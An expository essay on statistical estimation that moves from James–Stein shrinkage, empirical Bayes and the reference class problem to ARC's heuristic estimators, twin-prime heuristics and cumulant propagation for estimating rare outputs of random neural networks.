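Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, state the conditions. There must be at least three quantities, and the measurements must be independent and normally distributed, with the same known variance. The expected total squared error of the sample averages is then k. The James–Stein total is lower whatever the true values are, and it falls to 2 if the guess is right for all of them. A bad guess makes the saving tiny, but never turns it into a loss. (When S is less than k − 2, the multiplier is negative, and replacing it with zero reduces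 the error further.)

Noise spreads measurements out. On average, S is larger than the corresponding sum for the true values by exactly k, so the measurements tend to lie too far from μ, even if the quantities are unrelated. Pulling them all toward μ by a suitable fraction corrects for this. The multiplier in the formula estimates the shrinkage weight. With a sampling variance of 1, that weight is 1 − 1/(1 + τ²), and (k − 2)/S is an unbiased estimate of 1/(1 + τ²).

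### Batting averages

The statistician John Tukey said in 1972 that methods like Stein's would save no more than 10% in practice. Efron and Morris answered with a study of 18 major league baseball players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season. They used only those results to predict each player's batting average (the share of at-bats that produce a hit) for the rest of the season. They shrank each player's early average towards the average of all 18 players, about 27%, instead of towards a fixed guess. This version replaces k − 2 with k − 3 in the formula and needs at least four players.

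The estimated weight on a player's own record was only 0.21. Thurman Munson, for example, had hit 17.8% so far. His shrunk estimate was 24.4%, and he went on to hit 31.6%.

Efron and Morris measured the errors on a transformed scale that gives each average a variance of about 1. The total squared error was 17.56 for the players' own early averages and 5.01 for the shrunk estimates, a reduction of 71%. The shrunk estimate was closer for 15 of the 18 players.

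### Learning the weight from the data

Methods that estimate m and τ from the groups themselves are known as empirical Bayes. Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Shrink Responsibly*, describe a simple way to do it. The observed rates vary between groups partly because the groups really differ and partly because of noise, so we subtract the noise:

τ² ≈ variance of the observed rates − average squared standard error

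They apply this to estimates of how much each school in a North Carolina district raises its pupils' test scores. In elementary schools, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.121 and an average standard error of 0.052. After the subtraction, the standard deviation of the true effects is about 0.109. The average weight on a school's own figure was 0.81, and shrinkage reduced the estimated squared error by 24%. In middle schools, the average weight was higher, at 0.94, but the error fell by 55% because shrinkage greatly corrected a few schools' very noisy figures.

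When there are few groups, the subtraction is unreliable and can even give a negative variance. Hierarchical Bayes deals with this by treating m and τ as unknown quantities with probability distributions of their own, which *The Bayesian Way* (2025) calls hyperpriors. It works as follows:

1. Choose a distribution for m and τ that reflects what we know before seeing the data.
2. Update it using all the groups. If their rates differ by little more than chance would produce, small values of τ become more probable.
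3. For each group, average the shrunk estimates over the plausible values of m and τ.

Averaging treats all the groups as one class if τ, the standard deviation between groups, is zero, and it treats each group separately if τ is very large. Most cases fall in between, and statisticians call the result partial pooling.

A mistake about τ matters mainly for small groups. In the relapse example, if we wrongly put τ at 3 points instead of 6, the broad rate counts as much as 256 extra patients instead of 64. With 20 records, the weight on the group's own rate drops from 0.24 to 0.07. With 10,000 records, that weight is above 0.97 either way.

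Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, found the same pattern when estimating how consistently AI systems answer test questions. A system with a 90% chance of answering a question correctly has a 59% chance of doing so five times in a row, but only about a 0.2% chance of doing so 60 times in a row. Anyone who takes five correct answers out of five to mean 100% will badly overestimate the system's consistency. On a set of 3,600 science questions with five attempts each, a hierarchical model reduced the average error in predicting results over 60 attempts from 13.65 percentage points to 1.42. But once there were as many attempts as the measure required, a standard unbiased count was more accurate than the model on every set of questions.

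### County poverty rates

Governments rely on shrinkage for official statistics. The US Census Bureau surveys households every year, but it publishes direct one-year figures only for counties with at least 65,000 people, according to *Fully Bayesian Benchmarking for Small Area Models with Count Data* (Bhowmick, Roy and colleagues, 2026). Samples from smaller counties are too noisy to use alone.

The Census Bureau estimates poverty in each county by averaging the county's survey figure with a prediction from tax returns, food assistance records and census data. According to the Bureau's *2010 - 2024 County-Level Estimation Details*, the prediction's weight is the survey figure's sampling variance divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the prediction's errors. If the sampling variance is three times the prediction's error variance, the prediction gets a weight of 75%. This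 is the shrinkage formula, with a prediction for each county in place of a single broad rate.

In January 2026, the Census Bureau (2026) released poverty estimates for 3,143 counties and 13,126 school districts. County poverty rates ranged from 3.8% to 55.7%, so shrinking every small county's estimate towards a national average would have badly underestimated poverty in the poorest ones. The federal government uses the figures to distribute money to schools with many pupils from poor families.

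### Which groups to pool

Choosing which groups to average is itself a choice of reference class. Efron and Morris pooled Munson with 17 other players who happened to have batted 45 times. They could have pooled him with other catchers or other players in their first full season, which would have changed the estimate.

Stein's theorem makes this problem worse, because it allows us to pool anything. Vassend and colleagues discuss an example in which Efron and Morris add the share of foreign cars in Chicago to the list of batting averages, and the expected total error still falls. But if 18 of 45 sampled cars are foreign and we add "40% foreign" to the list, the estimate for Roberto Clemente, the best hitter of the 18 players, rises from 29% to about 31%. If we describe the same cars as "60% domestic" instead, it rises to about 35%, though neither figure is evidence about Clemente.

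Part of the reply is that the method limits the damage. Adding an unrelated quantity makes the list more varied, which raises the estimate of τ, so every player's own record gets more weight. Pooling things that have little in common therefore tends to lose the benefit of shrinkage without making the total error much worse than it would be with no shrinkage. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports one such case, in which shrinking forecasts towards the average for a cluster of related questions did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. Related questions need not have similar answers. "Will it rain on Monday?" and "Will Monday be dry?" are closely related, but averaging their probabilities always gives 50%.

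This leaves open which groups to pool. Vassend and colleagues mention statisticians who would use shrinkage only when prior information identifies a sensible value to shrink towards. That seems right for a single case, because we have reason to think that a baseball player resembles other baseball players but no reason to think that he resembles Chicago's traffic.

### Cheng's proposal

In court, each side has an incentive to choose the class that helps it. Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, imagines a woman who developed cancer after a chemical spill and wants to show that the spill doubled her risk. To keep the estimate of her background risk low, she may compare herself with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer. The defendant will point out that she smokes, which puts her in a class with a higher background risk.

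Cheng proposes that courts treat each class as a statistical model. A class that is too narrow is like an overfitted model, which fits noise as if it were a real pattern, while one that is too broad is like an underfitted model, which leaves out real patterns. Statisticians have criteria for balancing the two errors, and a court could use one to compare the classes the parties put forward. Cheng concedes that nobody knows how to find the best of all possible classes, but a court only has to decide which side's class is better.

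One such criterion is the Akaike Information Criterion, or AIC:

AIC = 2d − 2 ln L

Here d is the number of quantities we estimate from the data, L is the probability of the data under the model, and a lower AIC is better. Suppose the parties in the relapse example disagree about whether to use the broad rate of 30% or the rate among the 20 matching patients. Only the narrow rate has to be estimated from those 20 records, so d is 1 for the narrow rate and 0 for the broad one. The narrow rate therefore has the lower AIC only if it raises ln L by more than 1. If 9 of the 20 relapsed, the gain is 0.996, and the court uses 30%. If 10 relapsed, the gain is 1.74, and the court uses 50%.

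One more relapse therefore moves the answer by 20 points, whereas the shrunk estimate moves only from 33.6% to 34.8%. Choosing a single reference class suits a trial in which the court must accept one side's figure. When a court needs the most accurate number, as in valuing a house, an average is usually better, and model selection is more useful for deciding which groups to include.

Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, thinks Cheng's approach is workable but prefers a simpler one. His method uses the class of cases that share all the recorded features correlated with the outcome. In one case that both discuss, a court had to estimate how much heroin Charles Shonubi had carried on seven earlier flights into New York. The court used the amounts found on other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport. Shonubi also worked as a toll collector,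 but there was no reason to think that toll collectors who smuggle drugs carry more or less than other smugglers.

If too few cases share all the relevant features, Franklin's method leaves us with several broader classes and no general rule for combining them. Franklin also doubts that simple models are better in themselves, and describes a more direct test, cross-validation. We leave out one case at a time and check how well the others predict it. We can use the same test to compare different ways of pooling.

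Such tests need many cases. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that when two models disagree about a large share of a population, the disagreement can be used to show that at least one is wrong and to improve it. A court with a single plaintiff has too few cases to use this method.

### Groups that really are unusual

Stein's theorem guarantees a lower expected total, not a lower error for every group. Hull and Kolesár give the exact limit. Shrinkage increases the expected error for any group whose true rate is further from m than:

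√(2τ² + σ²/n)

In the relapse example, this is about 14 points. If the groups' true rates follow a normal distribution, only about 2% of groups are that unusual, but shrinkage can make their estimates much less accurate. For a group with a true rate of 50%, it roughly doubles the expected squared error, from 0.0125 to 0.024.

This is a serious objection if we care about one particular group, and the reference class problem began with individuals such as Venn's John Smith. Hull and Kolesár accept that the unshrunk estimate protects better against a large error in any single case. But someone with no reason to think a case is unusual should expect shrinkage to help, since it helps in most cases. Their guarantee of a lower average error holds as long as the most unusual groups don't also tend to have the noisiest data, even if the true values aren't normally distributed.

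Shrinkage can make unusual groups easier to find. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) simulated clinical trials in which a treatment failed in one subgroup of patients. That subgroup had the worst estimated effect in 51% of trials without shrinkage and 63–67% with it. This is probably because small subgroups often look worst by chance, and shrinkage moves their estimates the most toward the overall average.

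Efron and Morris included Clemente because they expected an exceptional hitter to be a hard test for the method. His early average was 40%, the shrunk estimate was 29%, and he hit 34.6% for the rest of the season, so shrinkage did slightly worse than the early average. They also tried a version that limits how far any estimate can move from a player's own record. It gave an almost exactly right estimate of 35.1% for Clemente, but it held Munson's estimate down to 21.8%, which was further from his eventual 31.6% than the ordinary shrunk estimate was.

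Forty-five at-bats are too few to show whether a player is exceptional or just lucky. Efron and Morris expected the limit to help Clemente because he had hit so well in other years. A better use of that information would be to shrink his estimate towards his own record in earlier seasons.

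## The view that a finer heuristic explanation overrides a coarser one

Shrinkage gives weight to a broad class because the records for the narrow one are noisy. But a mathematical quantity can be hard to estimate without any noise, because the full calculation would take too long. If a rough estimate ignores a relation that a more careful one takes into account, there is little reason to average the two, and the careful estimate should replace the rough one.

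Much of the work on this view comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in Berkeley, California, where Christiano, Neyman and Xu wrote their 2022 paper.

### Why ARC wants an estimator

Testing a neural network on random inputs works badly for rare failures, because a test on n inputs reveals almost nothing about behaviour much rarer than 1 in n (Gabriel Wu, 2025, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*).

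ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simplified example of how knowing a network's structure could help. Suppose a second program checks the network's outputs and reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million, and we know from the structure that the three are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then (10⁻⁶)³, or 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that probability directly by sampling would take roughly 10¹⁸ inputs, but about 3 million are enough to estimate each condition's probability separately.

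ARC's long-term plan, according to one of its researchers, is to record the structure a network acquires during training, use that structure to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure, and train the network until the estimate is acceptably small.

ARC does not expect people to understand the description of the structure, which could be as long as the network itself. It also does not expect a proof, since proving anything precise about a large network is probably infeasible. In *ARC paper*, Jenner (2022) places heuristic arguments between interpretability research, which looks for explanations that people can follow, and formal verification, which requires certainty.

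The heuristic estimator G(Y | π) is the algorithm that would turn such arguments into a number. ARC compares it to a proof checker because it only works out what the supplied arguments imply and does not search for new ones. Unlike a proof checker, it always returns a best guess, even without a complete proof.

For example, let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, ..., √120. Without any arguments, the best guess for each digit is 4.5, so the estimate is 90. An argument that calculates the digit for √101, which is 5, raises the estimate to 90.5. A second argument, which calculates the digit for √102 as 4, lowers the estimate back to 90. With all twenty calculations, the estimate is exact.

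### What an estimator should do

Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have:

- **Constants.** The estimate of a known number c is c.
- **Linearity.** G(aX + bY | π) = aG(X | π) + bG(Y | π), for any fixed numbers a and b.
- **Respect for proofs.** If someone can prove that X is at least 0, some argument must keep the estimate of X at 0 or above, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
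- **Irrelevant arguments.** An argument that has no bearing on X does not change the estimate of X.
- **Repetition and order.** Repeating or rearranging the arguments changes nothing.
- **Presumption of independence.** If π gives no reason to think that X and Y are related, then G(XY | π) = G(X | π) × G(Y | π).

Linearity rules out some natural estimation methods. Suppose an estimator always returns the midpoint of the range that the arguments prove possible. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. There are four combinations of values, and the estimator gives each a probability of 1/2. Exactly one combination is correct, so linearity requires the probabilities to add up to 1, but they add up to 2.

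The properties about irrelevant arguments and independence are informal, because nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "related" precisely enough for a program. Logicians had the same trouble when they tried to infer that green birds fly from the default that birds fly. ARC later added the idea that an estimator should be unable to predict its own errors.

No property on the list requires a finer argument to override a coarser one. The finer argument's priority comes from the wording of the last property, which allows the estimator to multiply only while π contains no reason to think that X and Y are related. This is very close to Reiter's default rules, which apply unless something known blocks them.

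### Overriding among the primes

In the earlier example, we replaced the default estimate of N/(ln N)² prime pairs x and x + 1 with the correct count of one, the pair 2 and 3. Nobody would average the two answers, because the first depended on an assumption we now know is false.

Twin primes, which are pairs x and x + 2 such as 11 and 13, start with the same default but need only an adjustment. If x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime. Multiples of 3 have the opposite effect. If the two numbers were independent, the chance that neither is a multiple of 3 would be (2/3)², or 4/9. In fact both avoid multiples of 3 only when x leaves a remainder of 2, which has a chance of 1/3, so we multiply the estimate by 3/4. The general correction for a prime p above 2, which follows from the reasoning in *On the Twin Prime Conjecture*, is:

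(1 − 2/p) / (1 − 1/p)²

We can apply these corrections one at a time to an estimate of the number of twin primes below a million. The formula N/(ln N)² gives every number up to N the same chance of being prime as N itself, although smaller numbers are more likely to be prime. Adding up 1/(ln x)² for each x up to N accounts for this and gives about 6,250.

| Relation taken into account | Correction | Estimated pairs below a million |
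|---|---|---|
| None | | 6,250 |
| Multiples of 2 | × 2 | 12,490 |
| Multiples of 3 | × 3/4 | 9,370 |
| Multiples of 5 | × 15/16 | 8,780 |
| Multiples of 7 | × 35/36 | 8,540 |
| Multiples of all larger primes | × 0.966 | 8,250 |

The actual number is 8,169. Together the corrections raise the default estimate by about 30%, although the first alone makes it less accurate. AMS's *Why Do We Expect Lots of Twin Primes?* counts the corrected formula's close fit as perhaps the strongest evidence that there are infinitely many twin primes.

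The mathematician Terence Tao (2012) describes both kinds of reasoning in *The probabilistic heuristic justification of the ABC conjecture*. Under his basic heuristic, we treat events as independent if there is no obvious reason for them to be strongly correlated. Under his advanced heuristic, if we can see what causes a correlation and suspect no other correlation, we treat the events as independent once we have fixed its cause. For twin primes, we fix the remainders that x leaves when divided by small primes, and then treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent. Tao admits that deciding what counts as an "obvious reason" is subjective.

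A relation can also be very hard to notice. By the basic heuristic, the equation a³ + b³ = c³ should have infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers, but they should be sparse, with about one for a and b up to 100 and about three for a and b up to a million. It has none because, as Christiano and colleagues explain, every large solution would have to come from a smaller one by a certain formula, and there are no small solutions to start from. This argument lowers the probability of a solution from 1 to 0.

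But the basic heuristic can be right even when it predicts only a few solutions. It also implies that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has infinitely many solutions, spread very thinly. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that there were none, and in 1988 Noam Elkies proved him wrong. The smallest solution has d = 422,481.

The ARC researcher's account holds that when a coarse heuristic argument is wrong, a more sophisticated one would explain the failure. ARC's research depends on this hope, and the evidence for it comes from the history of mathematics. In 1853, for instance, Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 slightly more often than a remainder of 1. Mathematicians eventually found a heuristic explanation, but by Christiano and colleagues' account it took them many decades. An explanation that late would not help anyone deciding whether to release a network.

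### A circuit with a shared input

A small circuit shows each step of a refinement. It has three inputs, z₁, z₂ and z₃, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. An OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, and an XOR gate outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The circuit is:

XOR(z₁ OR z₂, z₃ OR z₂)

We want to know how often it outputs 1. The coarse argument goes as follows:

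1. Each OR gate outputs 0 only if both its inputs are 0, so it outputs 1 with probability 3/4.
2. We know of no relation between the two OR gates, so we treat them as independent.
3. The XOR gate outputs 1 if one OR gate outputs 1 and the other outputs 0. This can happen in two ways, so the probability is 2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/8.

The finer argument starts from the observation that z₂ feeds both OR gates:

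1. If z₂ is 1, both OR gates output 1, so the XOR gate outputs 0.
2. If z₂ is 0, the OR gates simply pass on z₁ and z₃, which differ half the time.
3. Each value of z₂ has probability 1/2, so the answer is ½ × 0 + ½ × ½ = 1/4.

This value is correct because the circuit outputs 1 for two of the eight possible inputs. The finer argument is an instance of Tao's advanced heuristic in which z₂ causes the correlation. Here it is a complete proof, because the OR gates share only z₂. In a larger circuit, fixing one shared input would usually leave other relations unexamined, so the finer argument would also be a default.

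We can also make the same correction by tracking how often both OR gates output 1, instead of splitting the problem into cases. This happens 5/8 of the time, compared with 9/16 if the gates were independent. The answer is then 3/4 + 3/4 − 2 × 5/8 = 1/4, as before. This approach is closer to how ARC's methods work. Cumulant propagation uses corrections of this sort throughout a network.

### The case for calling this specificity

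The finer argument about the circuit uses everything in the coarser one and adds another fact. This looks like Tweety's case, where someone who knows that Tweety is a penguin also knows that it is a bird.

Suppose the second OR gate in this circuit had its own input, z₄, in place of z₂. The new circuit would have 16 possible inputs and output 1 for 6 of them, so the coarse estimate of 3/8 would be correct for it. The original circuit corresponds to the 8 inputs for which z₂ and z₄ are equal, and 2 of those produce a 1. Noticing the shared input therefore moves us from a class with a frequency of 3/8 to a subclass with a frequency of 1/4, as Reichenbach would recommend.

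The twin-prime corrections also fit Poole's criterion for comparing arguments. The default argument needs only the density of the primes, and the corrected one also needs some facts about remainders. So any facts that activate the corrected argument also activate the default one, but not the other way round.

Refinement also resembles specificity in leaving other conclusions intact. A penguin's failure to fly is no reason to doubt that it has wings, and the shared input overturns only the assumption that the OR gates are independent. Each gate still outputs 1 three-quarters of the time. Averaging the two estimates to get 5/16 would be as unreasonable as averaging is for Tweety, because the finer estimate, 1/4, has no sampling noise that would justify moving it towards the coarser one, 3/8.

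Both views also have to exclude rigged descriptions. Thorn had to rule out classes such as "Bill and all the NCOs". Christiano and colleagues describe a similar problem for a model that treats the primes as a random set with the right density. If we could pick any true property of the primes and treat them as a random set with that property, we could reach any conclusion.

These parallels can explain why the finer estimate seems so clearly right in simple cases, but they do not show that every refinement narrows the reference class.

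### Where the likeness is imperfect

John Smith belongs to real groups of people, and an insurer can count how many of them survived. That frequency does not change when we describe the group's members differently. We invented the four-input circuit to match the coarse estimate, and we could have invented others. Christiano and colleagues draw a circuit that has the same output as ours for every input but uses different gates. Treating all of its gates as independent gives 30/64, or about 47%, where our version gave 37.5%. The coarse estimate therefore depends on how someone wrote the circuit down, much as the old shortest-path rule depended on how many intermediate classes someone had listed.

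The deductive estimators that ARC prefers also do not use samples in the usual way. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits and we know nothing about its structure, so the default estimate is that it outputs 1 half the time. We run it on 100 random inputs and it outputs 1 every time. A statistician would conclude that it nearly always outputs 1. According to Gabriel Wu, a deductive estimator should change its answer only for those 100 inputs. Since there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, its overall estimate hardly moves from 1/2.

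Christiano and colleagues accept that the sample is much more convincing evidence here. They set it aside because it does not explain why the circuit behaves as it does, and knowing why might matter for unfamiliar inputs or rare failures. ARC believes that if the circuit always outputs 1, there is a short explanation that would change the estimate. Until someone finds that explanation, the sample is the better choice for a person who only wants the best available estimate.

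Another difference is that the answer to a mathematical question is already fixed. Learning that Tweety is a penguin rules out every other kind of bird, but noticing that z₂ feeds both OR gates rules out nothing, because this was already part of the circuit's definition. ARC therefore offers conditional expectation only as an analogy, in which G(Y | π) is the best guess of someone who has done only the calculations in π. The reasoner's knowledge of the calculation becomes more specific, while the calculation stays the same. Poole's criterion has a similar difficulty with twin primes. It depends on which arguments would apply if the facts were different, but the remainders of prime numbers could not have been different.

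The most serious difference concerns estimates that are only partly refined. Suppose X, Y and Z are three values inside a network, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and we want the average of (X − 2Y + Z)². Multiplying out the square gives:

6 − 4E[XY] − 4E[YZ] + 2E[XZ]

Here E[XY] is the average of X times Y, which is 0 if the two are unrelated. Suppose the true averages of XY and YZ are both 0.9, and nobody has calculated the average of XZ.

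| Relations tracked | Estimate of the average square |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| XY and YZ, with XZ presumed to be 0 | −1.2 |
| XY and YZ, with XZ presumed to be 0.81 | 0.42 |

A square is never negative, so no class of inputs could have an average of −1.2. The coarsest estimate is at least possible, but adding two correct facts to it produced an impossible one. The problem is that if X and Z are both closely related to Y, they must also be related to each other. Presuming that they are related only through Y gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which leads to a sensible answer, in the spirit of Tao's advanced heuristic.

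Cumulant propagation can produce negative estimates of this kind, and probabilities below 0 or above 1. It has every property on Christiano and colleagues' list except respect for proofs. They reject simply replacing a negative estimate with 0, because that assumes the uncalculated terms exactly cancel the calculated ones. They can fix the problem for simple pairwise relations by using more computation, but for relations among more variables they know of no fix that avoids an exponential increase.

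Some refined estimates don't have this defect. If we track all the means and covariances in a network, we can replace the values in each layer with a normal distribution that has the same means and covariances. Every estimate is then an average over a genuine distribution, though not quite the right one. Gabriel Wu points out that this interpretation fails when we also track higher-order terms. Cumulant propagation can still be accurate, as the results for random networks show. But the proof that narrower reference classes give more accurate probabilities assumes that the broad figure is an average of the narrow ones, so it doesn't support estimates that aren't averages.

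## Whether more detail makes an estimate more accurate

Christiano and colleagues don't expect even an ideal estimator to have monotonic improvement, the property that an extra argument never moves an estimate further from the truth. They left it off their list of what an estimator should do, although it is appealing. Added detail can make an estimate less accurate because of bad luck, someone's choice of which details to supply, or a calculation that the estimator stops partway.

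### Bad luck in a single case

Suppose we want to estimate A + B + C, where each is either 1 or −1 and we know nothing more. Our best guess for each is 0, so we estimate the total as 0. Someone then proves that A is 1, which raises our estimate to 1. But B and C are both −1, so the true total is −1, and the valid proof has increased our error from 1 to 2.

The new estimate was still the better bet. If B and C are each equally likely to be 1 or −1, there are four equally likely cases once we know A:

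| B and C | True total | Error of the old estimate, 0 | Error of the new estimate, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| One of each (two cases) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

The proof improves the estimate in three of the four cases, and the average squared error falls from 3 to 2. The 280 patients for whom the broad recovery rate gave the better forecast are like the fourth case, where the added detail happened to make the estimate less accurate.

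### Selected arguments

That average assumes that nobody chose to prove something about A because of its value. Suppose a total is the sum of 100 numbers, of which fifty are 1 and fifty are −1, and each argument calculates one of the numbers. Someone who has seen all the numbers could supply arguments only for the 1s. The estimate would then move from 0 to 50, although the true total is 0 and every argument is correct.

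Unlike bad luck, this harm grows as more arguments arrive. Christiano and colleagues consider several defences and find that none works in general.

One approach is to keep adding arguments until the estimate settles. If the sum has finitely many terms, the estimate must settle eventually, but perhaps only after someone has calculated most of them. If the sum is infinite, the estimate may never settle. One example adds up f(x)/xˢ for x = 1, 2, 3 and so on, where each f(x) is 1 or −1 at random and s is between ½ and 1. The total is almost certain to be finite, but the positive terms alone add up to infinity, and the negative terms alone to minus infinity. However many terms the estimator has already received, someone can still push the estimate as high or as low as they like by choosing which terms to supply next.

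Another defence is a debate, in which one person argues for a high total and another for a low one, but this can favour the side whose individual pieces of evidence are larger. Suppose a third of the numbers in a long list are 2 and the rest are −1, so the total is 0. If the debaters take turns revealing one number each, the estimate after ten turns each is 20 − 10 = 10, and it rises by 1 with each further round. Christiano and colleagues construct an infinite sum in which the estimate rises without limit in this way.

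Proving that the quantity lies within some range doesn't solve the problem either. For example, one quantity must lie between −1 and 1, but someone could move its estimate back and forth between those limits forever.

Knowing how someone chose the arguments would help. If we know that a person has revealed every 1 among the 100 numbers, we can infer that the other fifty are −1 and get the correct total of 0. A judge can allow for this kind of selection when each side in Cheng's cancer case proposes the reference class that suits it, but a heuristic estimator can't, because it has no information about who selected the arguments or why.

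Christiano and colleagues think the problem may be limited to "poorly behaved" quantities such as these sums. For a quantity like the number of twin primes below a given size, they want there to be an argument that keeps the estimate near its present value, whatever misleading arguments someone adds. If selected arguments could also distort estimates of ordinary quantities, they say, the whole project would be in doubt.

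### Stopping an expansion early

Sometimes the estimation method itself makes added detail harmful, even when nobody is selecting arguments and luck plays no part. A standard formula called inclusion and exclusion shows how. It gives the probability that at least one of several events happens:

1. Add up the probabilities of the individual events.
2. This counts cases where two events happen together twice, so subtract the probability of each pair.
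3. This subtracts too much when three events happen together, so add back the probability of each group of three.
4. Continue with larger groups, subtracting and adding in turn.

Take ten independent events, each with a probability of 1/2. The probability that at least one happens is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.999. At order k, the formula adds or subtracts the number of groups of k events, divided by 2ᵏ:

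| Order | Amount added or subtracted | Running total | Distance from the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | 5 | 4.0 |
| 2 | −11.25 | −6.25 | 7.2 |
| 3 | +15 | 8.75 | 7.8 |
| 4 | −13.125 | −4.375 | 5.4 |
| 5 | +7.875 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | −3.281 | 0.219 | 0.78 |
| 7 | +0.938 | 1.156 | 0.16 |
| 8 | −0.176 | 0.980 | 0.02 |

The error grows until order 3, and most of the totals fall outside the range 0 to 1, so they can't be probabilities. A guess of 0 would be closer to the true value than the total at any order before 6.

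Every amount in the table is correct, but the estimate goes wrong by treating everything left out as zero. Someone who stops at order 2 in effect assumes that no three events ever happen together. This contradicts the figures already in the total, because on average five of the ten events happen.

Stopping early works well when the omitted amounts are small. If each event had a probability of 1/100, the running total would be 0.1 at order 1 and 0.0955 at order 2, and the true answer would be 0.0956.

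### How cumulant propagation works

Cumulant propagation also stops an expansion early. Cumulants are summary statistics of a distribution. The first-order ones are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. A third-order cumulant measures how three quantities vary together beyond what their means and covariances account for, and so on for larger groups. In a normal distribution, every cumulant above the second order is zero, so these higher-order cumulants measure how far a distribution is from normal. At order K, the method tracks cumulants up to order K and treats the rest as zero, apart from one correction described below.

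Wu and colleagues apply it to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Each layer has n units, and n is called the width. A unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and then applies an activation function. The main experiments use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The weights are random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 2/n, and the inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Given the weights of one particular network, the method estimates the average of each output as follows:

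1. **Inputs.** Every input has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and all other cumulants are 0.
2. **Linear step.** The mean of a weighted sum is the same weighted sum of the means. Covariances use the weights twice, third-order cumulants use them three times, and so on. This step adds no error of its own.
3. **Activation step.** The method treats the weighted sums as close to normal and calculates their cumulants after the activation function. For example, if a sum has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, its average after ReLU is about 0.40.
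4. **Output.** Repeat the last two steps for each layer, then report the means at the output.

The answer is exact with one hidden layer, because a weighted sum of normal inputs is normal. ReLU's outputs are not normal, so the answer becomes approximate from the next layer on. But in a wide network each unit adds up many small contributions, which makes the sums close to normal and keeps the omitted cumulants small.

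This simple version needs two corrections. At K = 2, the activation step uses only the first term of a series for each covariance. If two sums have means of 0, variances of 1 and a covariance of r, their covariance after ReLU is:

r/4 + r²/(4π) + smaller terms

When r is 0.1, the first term gives 0.025, and the true figure is about 0.026. But a variance is the covariance of a unit with itself, so r is 1, and the first term gives 0.25 when the true figure is 0.34. Covariances between different units typically shrink in proportion to 1/√n as the network gets wider, so the error in them fades, while the error in the variances remains. Wu and colleagues correct the variances with what they call power cumulants, which apply the series to powers of the activation function as well as to the function itself. At K = 2, this means calculating each variance from the average of the squared output.

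The other correction, used when K is odd, tracks one extra number called a trace, which is the sum of the next-order cumulants in which the units appear in pairs. At K = 1, it is the sum of all the units' variances. Each variance has only a small effect on the next layer, but variances are never negative, so their effects add up instead of cancelling. Without the trace, the K = 1 method treats every weighted sum as having a variance of 1, which gives an average of about 0.40 after ReLU. In these networks the first layer's sums have a variance of about 2, so the actual average is about 0.56, however wide the network is.

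### Results for random networks

Wu and colleagues tested networks with widths from 4 to 256, from 2 to 12 hidden layers, and K from 1 to 4. They compared the estimates with averages over about 17 billion sampled inputs.

For a fixed number of layers, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ once the network is wide enough. Doubling the width halves the error at K = 1 and divides it by 16 at K = 4. Wu and colleagues proved an upper limit of this form for polynomial activation functions, and their tests on ReLU networks with four hidden layers closely matched it. When they removed the two corrections, the error stopped shrinking with width for every K. Which terms the estimate tracked therefore mattered more than how many, since at K = 1 the trace adds only one number per layer.

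Higher orders also take more computation, because the number of cumulants of order K grows roughly as nᴷ. Wu and colleagues reduce the computation with a "factorized" version, which stores the highest-order cumulants in a compact form and gives the same estimates. In wide enough networks of a fixed depth, this version needs about 1/n as much computation as sampling to reach the same accuracy, provided the required accuracy is high enough.

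At width 256, the factorized versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. For comparison, a method that spreads its sampled inputs more evenly improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10.

Depth makes the estimate less accurate because each layer's approximations carry over into the next. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the width and the constant depends on K. With eight hidden layers and a width of 256, L/n is 1/32. If we ignore the constants, raising K from 3 to 4 should cut the error by a factor of about 32. But judging by the leading terms of their operation counts, raising K this way takes about 200 times as much computation. Taking 200 times as many samples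 would cut the squared error of sampling by a factor of 200, and this error doesn't grow with depth.

In narrow networks, a higher K can make the estimate worse, even ignoring the extra computation. With 12 hidden layers and a width of 16, L/n is 3/4, so we have little reason to expect the omitted terms to be small. Wu and colleagues left results off their charts when the error was more than ten times that of running the network on a single random input. Narrow networks like this one resemble the ten events with a probability of 1/2, while wide, shallow networks resemble the events with a probability of 1/100.

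A higher order was clearly worthwhile for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last activation function to record only whether a value exceeded 3, then estimated how often this happened. At K = 3, their method, cumulant propagation, used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. For probabilities below about 1 in 5,695, sampling did worse than always guessing zero. Cumulant propagation had a relative error of under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than that. A method that used only the mean and variance of the final sums did worse than one that also used their third-order cumulants, and both did worse than cumulant propagation.

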